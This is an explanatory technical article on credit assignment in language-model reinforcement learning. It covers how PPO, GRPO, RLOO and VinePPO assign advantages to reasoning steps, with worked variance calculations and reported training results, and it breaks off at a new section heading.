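# Credit assignment inside reasoning chains: VinePPO and implicit process rewards in language-model reinforcement learning

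## What one reward at the end can and cannot teach

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence caused its result. It is a central difficulty of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The problem is acute for large language models. To improve a model's mathematics, a developer can have it write out a solution, then give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The solution may run to thousands of words, but the model receives only a single number, after it has finished writing.

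A single reward at the end of a solution is easy to provide, and models can learn from it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train its R1 model to produce long chains of reasoning without any supervised examples of reasoning. It is still an open question how much more a model could learn from the same solutions if the training signal also distinguished good steps from bad ones.

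### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes problems as *Markov decision processes*, which consist of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the problem plus the response so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The *policy* is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy. Every token earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns the *outcome reward*. Later rewards are usually not discounted for delay, because every response ends.

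Transitions are deterministic because the next prefix is always the old prefix plus the chosen token. The only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. This doesn't hold for an agent that runs commands or browses the web, because its tools and web pages can return different results from one attempt to the next.

Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the response, $R$ for the outcome reward and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. Training tries to raise the expected outcome reward:

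$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many reasoning recipes now switch the penalty off.

### Value, advantage and a two-step example

Suppose a policy can begin a problem in two ways. It writes step A with probability 0.25, and from there it reaches the right answer 80% of the time. It writes step B with probability 0.75, and from there it reaches the right answer 20% of the time. After either step, it writes a filler step such as "Let us now simplify", which doesn't change its chance of success. It then writes the rest of the solution and an answer.

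The *value* of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the policy carries on from it, $V(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]$. Before anything is on the page the value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. After A it is 0.8, and after B it is 0.2. The *advantage* of a token or step is the change in value that it causes. With deterministic transitions and no reward before the end, this is simply

$$A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

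with $R$ in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ for the last action. Step A therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.35 = +0.45, step B has 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, and the filler has 0. An advantage compares an action with the policy's own average behaviour at that prefix, so the advantages of A and B, weighted by their probabilities, come to zero.

The advantages along a rollout sum to $R-V_0$, the outcome minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel in pairs. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put this identity at the centre of *OPPO*, their method for token-level credit, and describe $R-V_0$ as a budget. The outcome fixes the total, so the only thing left to decide is how to spread it over the steps. The example has four kinds of rollout.

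| Rollout | Probability | True advantage of first step | Of filler | Of the rest | Outcome minus 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 0.20 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.65 |
| A, wrong answer | 0.05 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| B, right answer | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.65 |
| B, wrong answer | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

Filler is common in real solutions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance of success before and after each step on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps changed that chance little or not at all.

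### The policy gradient

To raise $J$, a training program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Differentiating $J$ and using $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

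This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is called the *score*, and it is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely after prefix $s_t$. The method is to sample some responses and raise the probability of every token in each one in proportion to the reward for the whole response.

With rewards of 0 and 1 this rule never pushes anything down directly. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward, so that a response which does worse than expected counts against its tokens. Subtraction costs nothing on average, because the scores of all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, cancel:

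$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every option up equally changes nothing. The argument needs the baseline to be independent of the token under judgment. It may depend on the prefix, and the natural choice is the value $V(s_t)$. Averaging over what comes after each token then turns the estimator into the form that Kazemnejad and colleagues, like most of the literature, start from:

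$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Both formulas have the same expectation, so a method that uses the true advantages and one that uses only the final outcome update the model in the same direction on average.

In the example, the baseline is 0.35 and every step of a rollout gets the credit $R-0.35$. Step A then gets 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × (−0.35) = +0.45 on average, and step B gets 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × (−0.35) = −0.15. These averages equal the true advantages, even though no step was labelled.

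After step A, any filler sentence also receives +0.45 on average, although its true advantage is zero. Suppose the policy has two wordings for the filler and picks each half the time. Both average +0.45 after A and −0.15 after B, so in the long run training favors neither. The undeserved credit cancels across samples, but it is still present within each one.

### PPO and its critic

Strictly, the policy gradient holds only for the policy that produced the rollouts. Sampling is expensive, though, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on one batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes this reuse safer. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximizes

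$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Treat step A as one action with a positive advantage. The objective then stops improving once A's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, and the incentive to go further on this batch disappears. For step B, with its negative advantage, the incentive to push down ends at 0.60. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty when an update has moved a probability the harmful way, so the clipped objective is a pessimistic estimate of the unclipped one. The guard made a large difference in the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clipping or other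 penalty averaged −0.39.

PPO takes its advantages from a *critic*, a second network $V_\phi$ that learns to predict values by regression on the outcomes of past rollouts. From its predictions PPO forms a surprise term for every token, $\delta_t=r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$, and then sums the present and later surprises with fading weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

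This is generalized advantage estimation without discounting. Suppose the critic in the example is perfect, and a rollout opens with A and ends correctly. The surprises are +0.45 for A, 0 for the filler and +0.20 for the rest. At $\lambda=0$, each step's credit is its surprise, which matches its true advantage. At $\lambda=1$, each step's credit is the final outcome minus the value of its own prefix: +0.65, +0.20 and +0.20. The critic now serves only as a baseline, and the filler again gets credit because later steps happened to go well.

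A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. Even a setting close to 1 relies heavily on the critic in long responses. With $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise a hundred tokens later counts for less than 1% of its size. Any error in the critic enters the gradient as *bias*, which more samples do not average away, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found large errors on reasoning problems. The critic is also another large network to hold in memory, when training may already require the policy, the reference model and a reward model.

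### RLOO and GRPO: comparing answers to the same problem

A cheaper baseline is available to anyone willing to sample the same problem several times. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for treating the whole response as a single action, on the ground that only whole responses receive a reward. They revived an estimator known as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. It draws $k$ responses to a problem and judges each against the average of the others:

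$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Because response $i$ has no part in its own baseline, the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group of $G$ responses and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}\quad\text{for every token } t \text{ of response } i.$$

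*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses. The formula's right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a phrase like "Let us now simplify". RLOO assigns credit in the same way.

In a perfectly representative group of twenty responses from the example, five open with A, of which four succeed, and fifteen open with B, of which three succeed. The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. RLOO gives each successful response an advantage of +0.68 and each failure −0.37, while GRPO gives +1.36 and −0.73. Under either rule, three of the seven responses with a positive advantage opened with B, the bad step.

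*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that including a response's own reward in the mean multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$ without changing its direction. The other difference between the formulas, dividing by the standard deviation, changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. A problem with a 2% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a given gap between reward and mean counts about 3.4 times as much there as on the example problem. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason.

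None of these rules gives a learning signal when every response in the group gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. With groups of four, this would happen on the example problem 19% of the time. It always happens on a problem that the policy never solves, and no method of dividing credit among steps can derive a preference from identical outcomes.

### Where the noise comes from

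An estimator that is right on average can still be wrong on most individual samples. In the example, one rollout in five pushes the choice between A and B in the wrong direction. 5% of rollouts open with A and fail, so A is penalized, and 15% open with B and succeed by luck, so B is reinforced. In every rollout, the filler wording that happened to appear also becomes more or less likely depending on the outcome.

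*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that when transitions are deterministic, the variance of the final reward is exactly the sum of the variances added at each choice. The reward in the example has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The choice between A and B contributes 0.0675, the filler contributes nothing, and the rest of the solution contributes 0.16. So 70% of the variation in the reward is unrelated to the first step, yet outcome-only credit attributes all of it to that step. In a task with an unpredictable environment, the sum also includes variance that the policy's choices don't explain.

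The damage to the gradient is easy to compute if the policy has just one adjustable parameter for the first choice (the log-odds of A over B) and another for the filler's wording, with everything else fixed. The true gradient for the first parameter is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1125. A single rollout with the 0.35 baseline estimates it with a variance of 0.047, which is a standard deviation of 0.22, about twice the signal. Exact advantages would cut the variance to 0.017. The filler parameter has a true gradient of zero, but outcome-only credit gives its estimate a variance of 0.057. A sentence that does not matter adds more noise than the choice that decides the problem, because the policy was more evenly split over how to word it. (Without any baseline the two variances would be 0.109 and 0.088, so the baseline is earning its keep.)

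Wei and colleagues call the ratio of total variance to squared signal the *noise scale*. It is roughly the number of rollouts a batch needs before the noise in the average gradient is as small as the gradient itself. The noise scale is 3.7 for the first choice alone, 8.2 with one filler step, and about 450 with a hundred filler steps, each with its own two wordings. If the true advantages were known, it would be 1.3 for any number of filler steps, because each filler step would receive exactly zero credit.

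Real models do not keep a separate parameter for every sentence, but the same mechanism applies to them. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum of a response's scores as a kind of random walk, which moves further from its starting point as the number of tokens grows. The single final reward multiplies this entire sum. A token that the policy gave a probability of 0.99 has a score close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum, while a token chosen where the policy was uncertain adds much more, whether or not the outcome depends on it.

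### What a variance formula has to assume

Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on gradient variance that is proportional to response length, but they don't prove that the variance itself grows in that proportion. For plain REINFORCE and a response of $H$ tokens, the variance of the gradient from one rollout is at most $CH$, where $C$ is a ceiling on the average squared length of a single token's score. First, given the prefix, the next score averages to zero, so scores at different positions are uncorrelated and the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their expected squared lengths. Second, the reward is never larger than 1, so multiplying by it cannot increase that expected squared length.

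The limit on the variance assumes that the policy and the mix of problems stay fixed while the rollouts are drawn. It also assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 at any length; if each token could earn its own reward and these accumulated, the limit would grow with the cube of $H$. The ceiling $C$ must hold at every position and must not rise with length. Applying the result to the noise scale also requires that the true gradient not shrink as responses get longer. If it does shrink, the limit on the noise scale grows faster than length.

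The actual variance can also be lower than the limit. In the example, the limit is 0.5, while the variance with the baseline is about 0.10. Adding up the tokens' separate contributions would give the exact variance only if the scores remained uncorrelated after being multiplied by the reward. That holds for the invented filler steps, whose wording has no link to the outcome, but there is no reason to expect it of a real solution. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about the variance estimate in *OPPO*, which they offer only as an indication of direction. The limit also does not cover several features of practical systems that Wei and colleagues list: GRPO's group baseline, PPO's use of critic predictions, averaging over tokens when responses differ in length, and the masking of tokens whose probabilities have moved too far.

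How the noise grows with episode length has to be measured, and so far the measurements come from small problems. Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two simulated control tasks, giving the reward only after the final action, and lengthened the episodes from 5 actions to 200. The noise scale of GRPO's estimator, without the division by the standard deviation, rose from 13 to 533 in the simpler task and from 144 to 4,032 in the harder one. It therefore grew 41-fold and 28-fold while length grew 40-fold, which is roughly in proportion. They did not measure this noise scale in a language model.

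Language models might fare better. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a handful of tokens at each position, so the scores should be small and destructive updates rare. In their experiments, which trained models on human preferences for dialogue and summaries, PPO did best at $\lambda=1$, the noisiest and least biased setting, and got steadily worse as $\lambda$ fell. This concentration of probability lowers $C$, possibly by a lot, but doesn't change $H$.

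### How long the responses have become

$H$ has grown. Zhang's survey of credit assignment methods, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts a typical solution to a grade-school word problem at about 500 tokens and a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents that browse, call tools or repair software take 10 to 100 or more turns, and their transcripts routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One software-repair setup that Zhang cites averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, capping each attempt at 65,536 tokens and 64 turns. The attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns, and each still ended in one reward.

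In Zhang's example, an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and then acts correctly dozens of times, and a single penalty at the end of the task applies equally to all of those actions. A large enough batch will separate the bad call from the correct actions, but the number of rollouts needed depends on the noise scale, and each rollout is long and takes a lot of compute.

A learned scorer can replace an answer checker as the source of reward. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is trained to score whole responses, so even a perfect one would give step B full credit whenever B led to the right answer by luck. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step or token, so a good one could score A above B, and give the filler no credit, before the response reached an answer.

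## VinePPO: valuing each step by sampling continuations

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, is PPO with the critic replaced by sampled continuations, so valuing a step requires no trained scorer. To value step A in the running example, one can stop the solution right after A, have the policy finish it nine separate times, and calculate the fraction of correct answers. Nine more attempts from the bare problem give the success rate before A, and subtracting that from the rate after A estimates A's advantage.

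### A method from simulated robots

The "vine" in VinePPO comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced an ancestor of PPO and described two ways of collecting data. In the ordinary one, the policy runs from start to finish, and each action gets credit for the rewards that followed it. The vine procedure begins with the same full runs, then picks some of the states along them, tries several actions from each, and follows every action with a short extra run. It is called "vine" because the extra runs branch off the full runs like shoots from a stem.

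For the same number of sampled action values, the vine procedure gives a much less noisy estimate of the training objective. Schulman and colleagues reduced the noise further by using the same random numbers for every run that branched from a given state, so that luck affected each run in the same way. But the procedure requires returning to exactly the same state many times, which a simulator can do by reloading its saved variables and a physical robot cannot.

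Text generation is much easier to rewind because the program only has to feed the same prefix back into the model. VinePPO, developed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, relies on this property.

The two methods use the branches differently, though. The 2015 procedure compared several actions from each chosen state and used all of them in the update. VinePPO updates the policy only on the original rollout. It uses the branches to estimate success rates for prefixes of that rollout, then discards them.

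### The algorithm

Each training iteration starts as in PPO, with the policy writing a batch of rollouts. A simple rule then cuts every rollout into steps. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, a later method that reuses VinePPO's code, describe the rule as a heuristic such as splitting at line breaks. From the bare problem, and from the end of every step except the last, the policy writes $K$ new continuations. A checker gives each one a reward of 0 or 1, and the average is the estimated value of the prefix:

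$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(x,y^{(k)}\big),\qquad y^{(k)}\ \text{starts with}\ s_t\ \text{and continues under}\ \pi_\theta.$$

The estimated advantage of a step is the change in this value, plus any reward that the step itself earns:

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is a whole step. The reward $r$ is zero for every step except the last, where it equals the outcome reward. Nothing remains to sample after the last step, so $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ is zero there. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage. These advantages replace the critic's estimates in PPO's clipped objective, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

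Suppose a rollout opens with A, adds the filler and ends in a wrong answer. Suppose also that, of the $K=9$ continuations sampled at each point, 3 succeed from the bare problem, 7 after A and 8 after the filler. The last column shows the credit GRPO gave to failures in the group of twenty described earlier.

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | VinePPO credit | True advantage | GRPO credit |
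|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/9 | 7/9 | +0.44 | +0.45 | −0.73 |
| Filler | 7/9 | 8/9 | +0.11 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Rest | 8/9 | 0 (wrong answer) | −0.89 | −0.80 | −0.73 |

Although this rollout failed, VinePPO uses it to make step A more likely. GRPO would make step A less likely and penalize the filler as much as the mistake that followed.

The filler's +0.11 is entirely sampling error, caused by one extra success in nine continuations. The same error makes the last step's penalty 0.11 larger. An error in the estimated value of an intermediate prefix moves credit between the steps on either side of it, raising one by as much as it lowers the other. The total doesn't change, because the credits always sum to the outcome minus the estimated starting value, here −3/9.

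Zhang's survey gives a different formula for VinePPO, in which a token's advantage is the final reward minus the estimated value of its prefix. Under that formula, A would get a credit of −0.33 on this rollout and the filler −0.78. The formula is PPO's $\lambda=1$ setting with a sampled baseline, so later mistakes lower the credit of every earlier step. VinePPO can reward a good step in a failed solution because it takes the difference between successive values.

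### Why the gradient is unbiased for any K

A success rate from nine attempts is a crude number, and one from a single attempt can only be 0 or 1. Both are still right on average. The continuations from a prefix come from the same policy that wrote the rollout, so their expected reward is the prefix's true value, by definition. For any step but the last, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(s_t,a_t)\mid s_t,a_t\big]=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=A(s_t,a_t).$$

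For the last step, the observed reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$, and the same reasoning holds. The policy gradient is linear in each advantage, so using an unbiased estimate of the advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The number of continuations affects only the variance of the gradient estimate.

The estimate $\hat V(s_t)$ is also a valid baseline because its continuations start before step $a_t$ and are independent of it. If the rollout itself counted as one of the $K$ continuations, the baseline would depend on $a_t$, much as a response's own reward enters its baseline in GRPO.

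Each sampled value is the "after" value for one step and the "before" value for the next. This correlates the errors in neighbouring steps, but the gradient stays unbiased because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated.

The argument holds only if the continuations use the same sampling settings as the rollout, since a policy sampled at a lower temperature (which favours its more likely tokens) may have a different success rate. The reward must also be the one that training is meant to raise. Less obviously, the training code must compute scores from the same distribution that the tokens were sampled from. In the settings that Guo and colleagues list for their short-solution experiments, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the probability. If the training code then computes scores from the full distribution, those scores no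 longer average exactly to zero over the sampled tokens, which leaves a small bias that no number of continuations removes. Zhang notes more broadly that the estimate is unbiased only for the sampling procedure actually in use, and that feeding a prefix back in may not reproduce the model's exact internal state.

### What clipping and repeated updates change

PPO reuses each batch for several updates. Guo and colleagues, who kept most of VinePPO's settings, sampled 512 rollouts per iteration and made two passes over them in minibatches of 64, for sixteen updates per batch. Only the first update starts from the policy that generated the rollouts. At that point every probability ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the argument above applies in full.

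By the second update, the sampled values are out of date because the policy has changed. If training has raised A's probability from 0.25 to 0.30, the starting value is now 0.38 instead of 0.35, and A's true advantage has fallen from 0.45 to 0.42. Sampling more continuations from the old policy would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the old value more precise. The gap stays small as long as the policy changes little within a batch, and VinePPO estimates the values again at the next iteration.

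Clipping introduces a bias that depends on $K$. The clipped objective treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the sign of a noisy estimate can decide whether a step contributes to the gradient. For example, if the filler after A is treated as one action and earlier updates have raised the probability of the chosen wording from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2. A positive estimate then produces no gradient, while a negative one produces its full gradient. The true advantage is zero, but with nine continuations per prefix, the average estimate is about −0.075 once the positive estimates count as zero. This bias pushes the wording back towards its old probability, which is the cautious direction. Using four times as many continuations would halve it.

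For step A the same distortion is negligible, because its estimated advantage almost never comes out negative.

### How noisy nine continuations are

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so the variance of an estimated value is $V(1-V)/K$. An advantage is the difference between two independent estimates, and their variances add. For step A at $K=9$ this gives

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.35\times0.65}{9}\approx0.043,$$

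a standard deviation of about 0.21 around the true +0.45. The filler has a success rate of 0.8 on both sides, or 0.2 on both sides if it follows B, and its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.19 around zero.

That is precise enough for step A, whose estimated advantage is negative only about 1% of the time, whereas outcome-only credit penalizes A in 20% of the rollouts that contain it. Step B is harder to judge because its true advantage is only −0.15. Its estimate is wrongly positive 16% of the time and exactly zero another 16%, while outcome-only credit reinforces B in 20% of its rollouts. The filler receives exactly zero credit in only 24% of cases.

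These errors are smaller than the ones they replace. For the two-parameter policy of the first section, VinePPO at $K=9$ cuts the variance of the first choice's gradient from 0.047 to 0.025, and the variance of the filler's gradient from 0.057 to 0.009. The noise scale, roughly the number of rollouts needed for the noise to match the signal, changes as follows.

| Source of credit | Noise scale with one filler step |
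|---|---|
| Outcome minus the exact starting value | 8.2 |
| VinePPO, K = 1 | 13.4 |
| VinePPO, K = 3 | 5.4 |
| VinePPO, K = 9 | 2.7 |
| Exact advantages | 1.3 |

In this example, VinePPO's gradient at $K=1$ is unbiased but has higher variance than the gradient from the outcome alone. Each intermediate credit is the difference between two coin flips, whereas the outcome-only rule subtracts a known number from a single coin flip. Sampled values lower the variance only when $K \ge 2$.

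The $K$ needed depends on the prefix. Value estimates are noisiest when success and failure are equally likely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 at $K=9$, and the noise almost disappears when the outcome is nearly settled. If 98% of continuations from a point in the solution succeed, the estimated advantage of a filler step there has a standard deviation of only 0.07, and it is usually exactly zero because all eighteen continuations, nine from before the step and nine from after, succeed.

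### Counting the continuations

A ten-step rollout has ten prefixes to value: the bare problem and the ends of the first nine steps. At $K=9$ that takes 90 continuations. They are not all full solutions, since one that starts after the ninth step only has to write the tenth. If the steps are equally long and the continuations resemble the rollout, the total is

$$K\,\frac{T+1}{2}$$

full responses' worth of text for $T$ steps, or about 50 for this rollout.

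Guo and colleagues cite an average of about eight steps per solution to MATH problems. At their batch size of 512 rollouts, sampling nine continuations per prefix produces nearly 37,000 continuations per iteration, about as much text as 21,000 full responses.

The same effort could instead go into more rollouts with outcome-only credit. In the running example, with three steps of equal length, VinePPO at $K=9$ generates 19 responses' worth of text per rollout, counting the rollout itself. To bring the noise down to the size of the signal, VinePPO needs 2.7 rollouts, or about 51 responses' worth of text, while outcome-only credit needs 8.2 rollouts, or 8.2 responses' worth. Outcome-only credit would therefore be much more efficient if the amount of generated text were all that mattered.

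The comparison leaves out the compute needed for learning. An extra rollout helps only once the training program has computed a gradient through it, while a continuation needs no processing after its reward. Generation uses comparatively few resources per token, because software can produce many continuations in parallel and does not have to store the intermediate results that a gradient computation needs. The running example also puts VinePPO at a disadvantage, because the outcome stays uncertain until the last step. At a filler step where the chance of success is 98%, outcome-only credit with a baseline of 0.35 has a mean squared error of about 0.42, nearly a hundred times VinePPO's. Long stretches of text after the outcome is settled would therefore favour VinePPO, but only measured training times can show how the two methods compare for a real model.

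Hard problems raise the same trade-off. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no success, in which case GRPO gets no signal. If each rollout had eight steps, VinePPO would sample 576 continuations, of which between eleven and twelve should succeed on average. It could use them to identify which failed attempts had been on a promising path. But it would not train on the successful continuations themselves, whereas a method that sampled full rollouts instead could train on any that succeeded.

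### What PPO's critic had learned

Whether sampling continuations is worth the compute depends on how well an ordinary critic predicts values. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of PPO's critic with reference values estimated from 256 continuations per prefix. Each reference value's sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 0.031, which is small enough to expose large mistakes by the critic.

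The critic scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on a standard measure called *explained variance*. This is 1 minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the true values, so perfect predictions score 1 and a constant guess scores 0. The researchers also tested the critic on five alternative next steps from the same prefix, a comparison much closer to what credit assignment requires. For most of training, choosing among these steps by the critic's predictions was little better than choosing at random.

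These two results are compatible. Suppose the variance in value is 0.10 between problems but only 0.01 between alternative next steps from the same prefix. A critic that predicted each problem's average value and ignored the step would have an explained variance of 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, but it could only guess which next step was best. A critic can therefore score high by telling easy problems from hard ones, which GRPO already does without a second network by sampling a group of answers to each problem.

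In the running example, such a critic would predict 0.35 after both A and B. At $\lambda=0$, PPO would then give the first step no credit, so the policy would not learn to prefer A. At $\lambda=1$, every step would get the outcome minus 0.35, as under outcome-only credit, so PPO would gain nothing from the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods that drop the critic do surprisingly well.

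The critic's errors also grew along the reasoning chain. Errors in sampled values should shrink instead, because the $V(1-V)$ term in their variance falls as a solution approaches its answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the critic is inaccurate because each problem is almost its own environment, and training provides only a few responses to each, for example eight. Responses to one problem share the same beginning and then diverge, so the critic is trained on few examples of any particular late prefix. This could explain why its errors grow, but it doesn't establish the cause. It also doesn't mean that critics can't work in general, and other researchers have since proposed ways to fix them.

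### Training results

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two mathematics models, DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion), on problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO on both datasets. It also beat GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use policy gradients, RestEM and DPO. RestEM retrains the model on its own correct solutions, and DPO trains it on pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

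On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, the GRPO baseline reached 44.6%. Guo and colleagues reran GRPO on the same code and got 45.7%, so the baseline run was not unusually weak. Their own method scored highest at 56.7%, about 6 points above PPO. That puts PPO near 51%, and VinePPO scored between PPO and their method. VinePPO's lead was therefore less than 6 points over PPO and at least 6 over GRPO. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, Guo and colleagues found that their method roughly matched VinePPO and beat the rest.

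As expected, VinePPO's iterations were slower than PPO's, by up to 2 times for the 7B model and up to 5 times for the 1.1B model. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster on the larger model and 3.0 times faster on the smaller one, so it must have needed far fewer iterations. On the smaller model, it must have needed less than a third as many, or one-fifteenth as many if every iteration was 5 times slower.

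This is better evidence than a comparison at equal numbers of iterations, which would have left out the compute used to sample the continuations. The comparison with PPO also isolates the effect of advantage estimation, because the two methods differ in nothing else. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less informative. The arithmetic of the running example suggests that they would compete best with VinePPO by using the same number of samples to form larger groups, and beating them at an ordinary group size doesn't show that VinePPO would beat them in that setting.

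An ablation over $K$, the number of continuations sampled per prefix, supports the view that better value estimates caused the gain. Models trained with a larger $K$ were more accurate, but $K$ should have made little difference if the benefit had come only from removing the critic. The result also agrees with the variance calculation, in which a single continuation per prefix is a poor substitute for a known baseline.

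VinePPO also generalized better. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the methods at equal accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO's models did better on the test problems, so its advantage is not just faster fitting of the training set. One possible explanation is that outcome-only credit reinforces every sentence of a lucky solution, including wording specific to that problem, while VinePPO concentrates credit on steps that changed the chance of success. Guo and colleagues saw signs of such overfitting with GRPO on GSM8K, where training accuracy kept rising while the number of distinct responses fell and validation accuracy levelled off early. Neither observation is enough to confirm this explanation.

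### Small models and short chains

All of this evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, writing solutions of perhaps eight steps to problems with checkable answers. Current reasoning models write much longer solutions. A DeepSeek-R1 response of 23,000 tokens might contain 300 steps, and valuing each with nine continuations would take about 2,700 continuations and 31 million tokens for a single rollout. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments on long reasoning chains because they considered it impractical. Later methods reduce the computation by valuing fewer points or by sharing samples in a tree.

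Longer chains also make each step's advantage harder to measure. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is at most 0.25, and the variances contributed by the individual steps add up to it. Eight equally important steps can therefore have typical advantages of up to 0.18, which is close to the noise at $K=9$. With 300 equally important steps, the typical advantage is at most 0.03, and estimates from nine continuations would be mostly noise. VinePPO is more likely to work well on long chains if a few steps decide the outcome and the rest barely matter. The finding that most steps on MATH change the chance of success little or not at all is encouraging, but it comes from short solutions.

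Longer chains also contain more self-correction, so an invalid step may barely lower the estimated value. Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip at a point where it would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, and that it corrects the slip in 95% of continuations. If it always fails when it misses the slip, the success rate falls only to 76%, giving the slip an advantage of −0.04. This correctly measures the change in expected reward, but it is a poor guide to whether the step was valid. It would also take more than 200 continuations per prefix to bring the noise down to the size of the effect. Conversely, a sound but unusual idea can get negative credit if the current policy cannot yet finish it.

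Training agents is subject to the same restriction that Schulman and colleagues faced in 2015. Once a model has sent an email, edited a file or changed a database, feeding the transcript back into it restores its text but does not undo these changes. To branch from the middle of such a task, the training system must save and restore the whole environment, which may be impossible for a live website.

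## Cheaper step values: segments, trees and better critics

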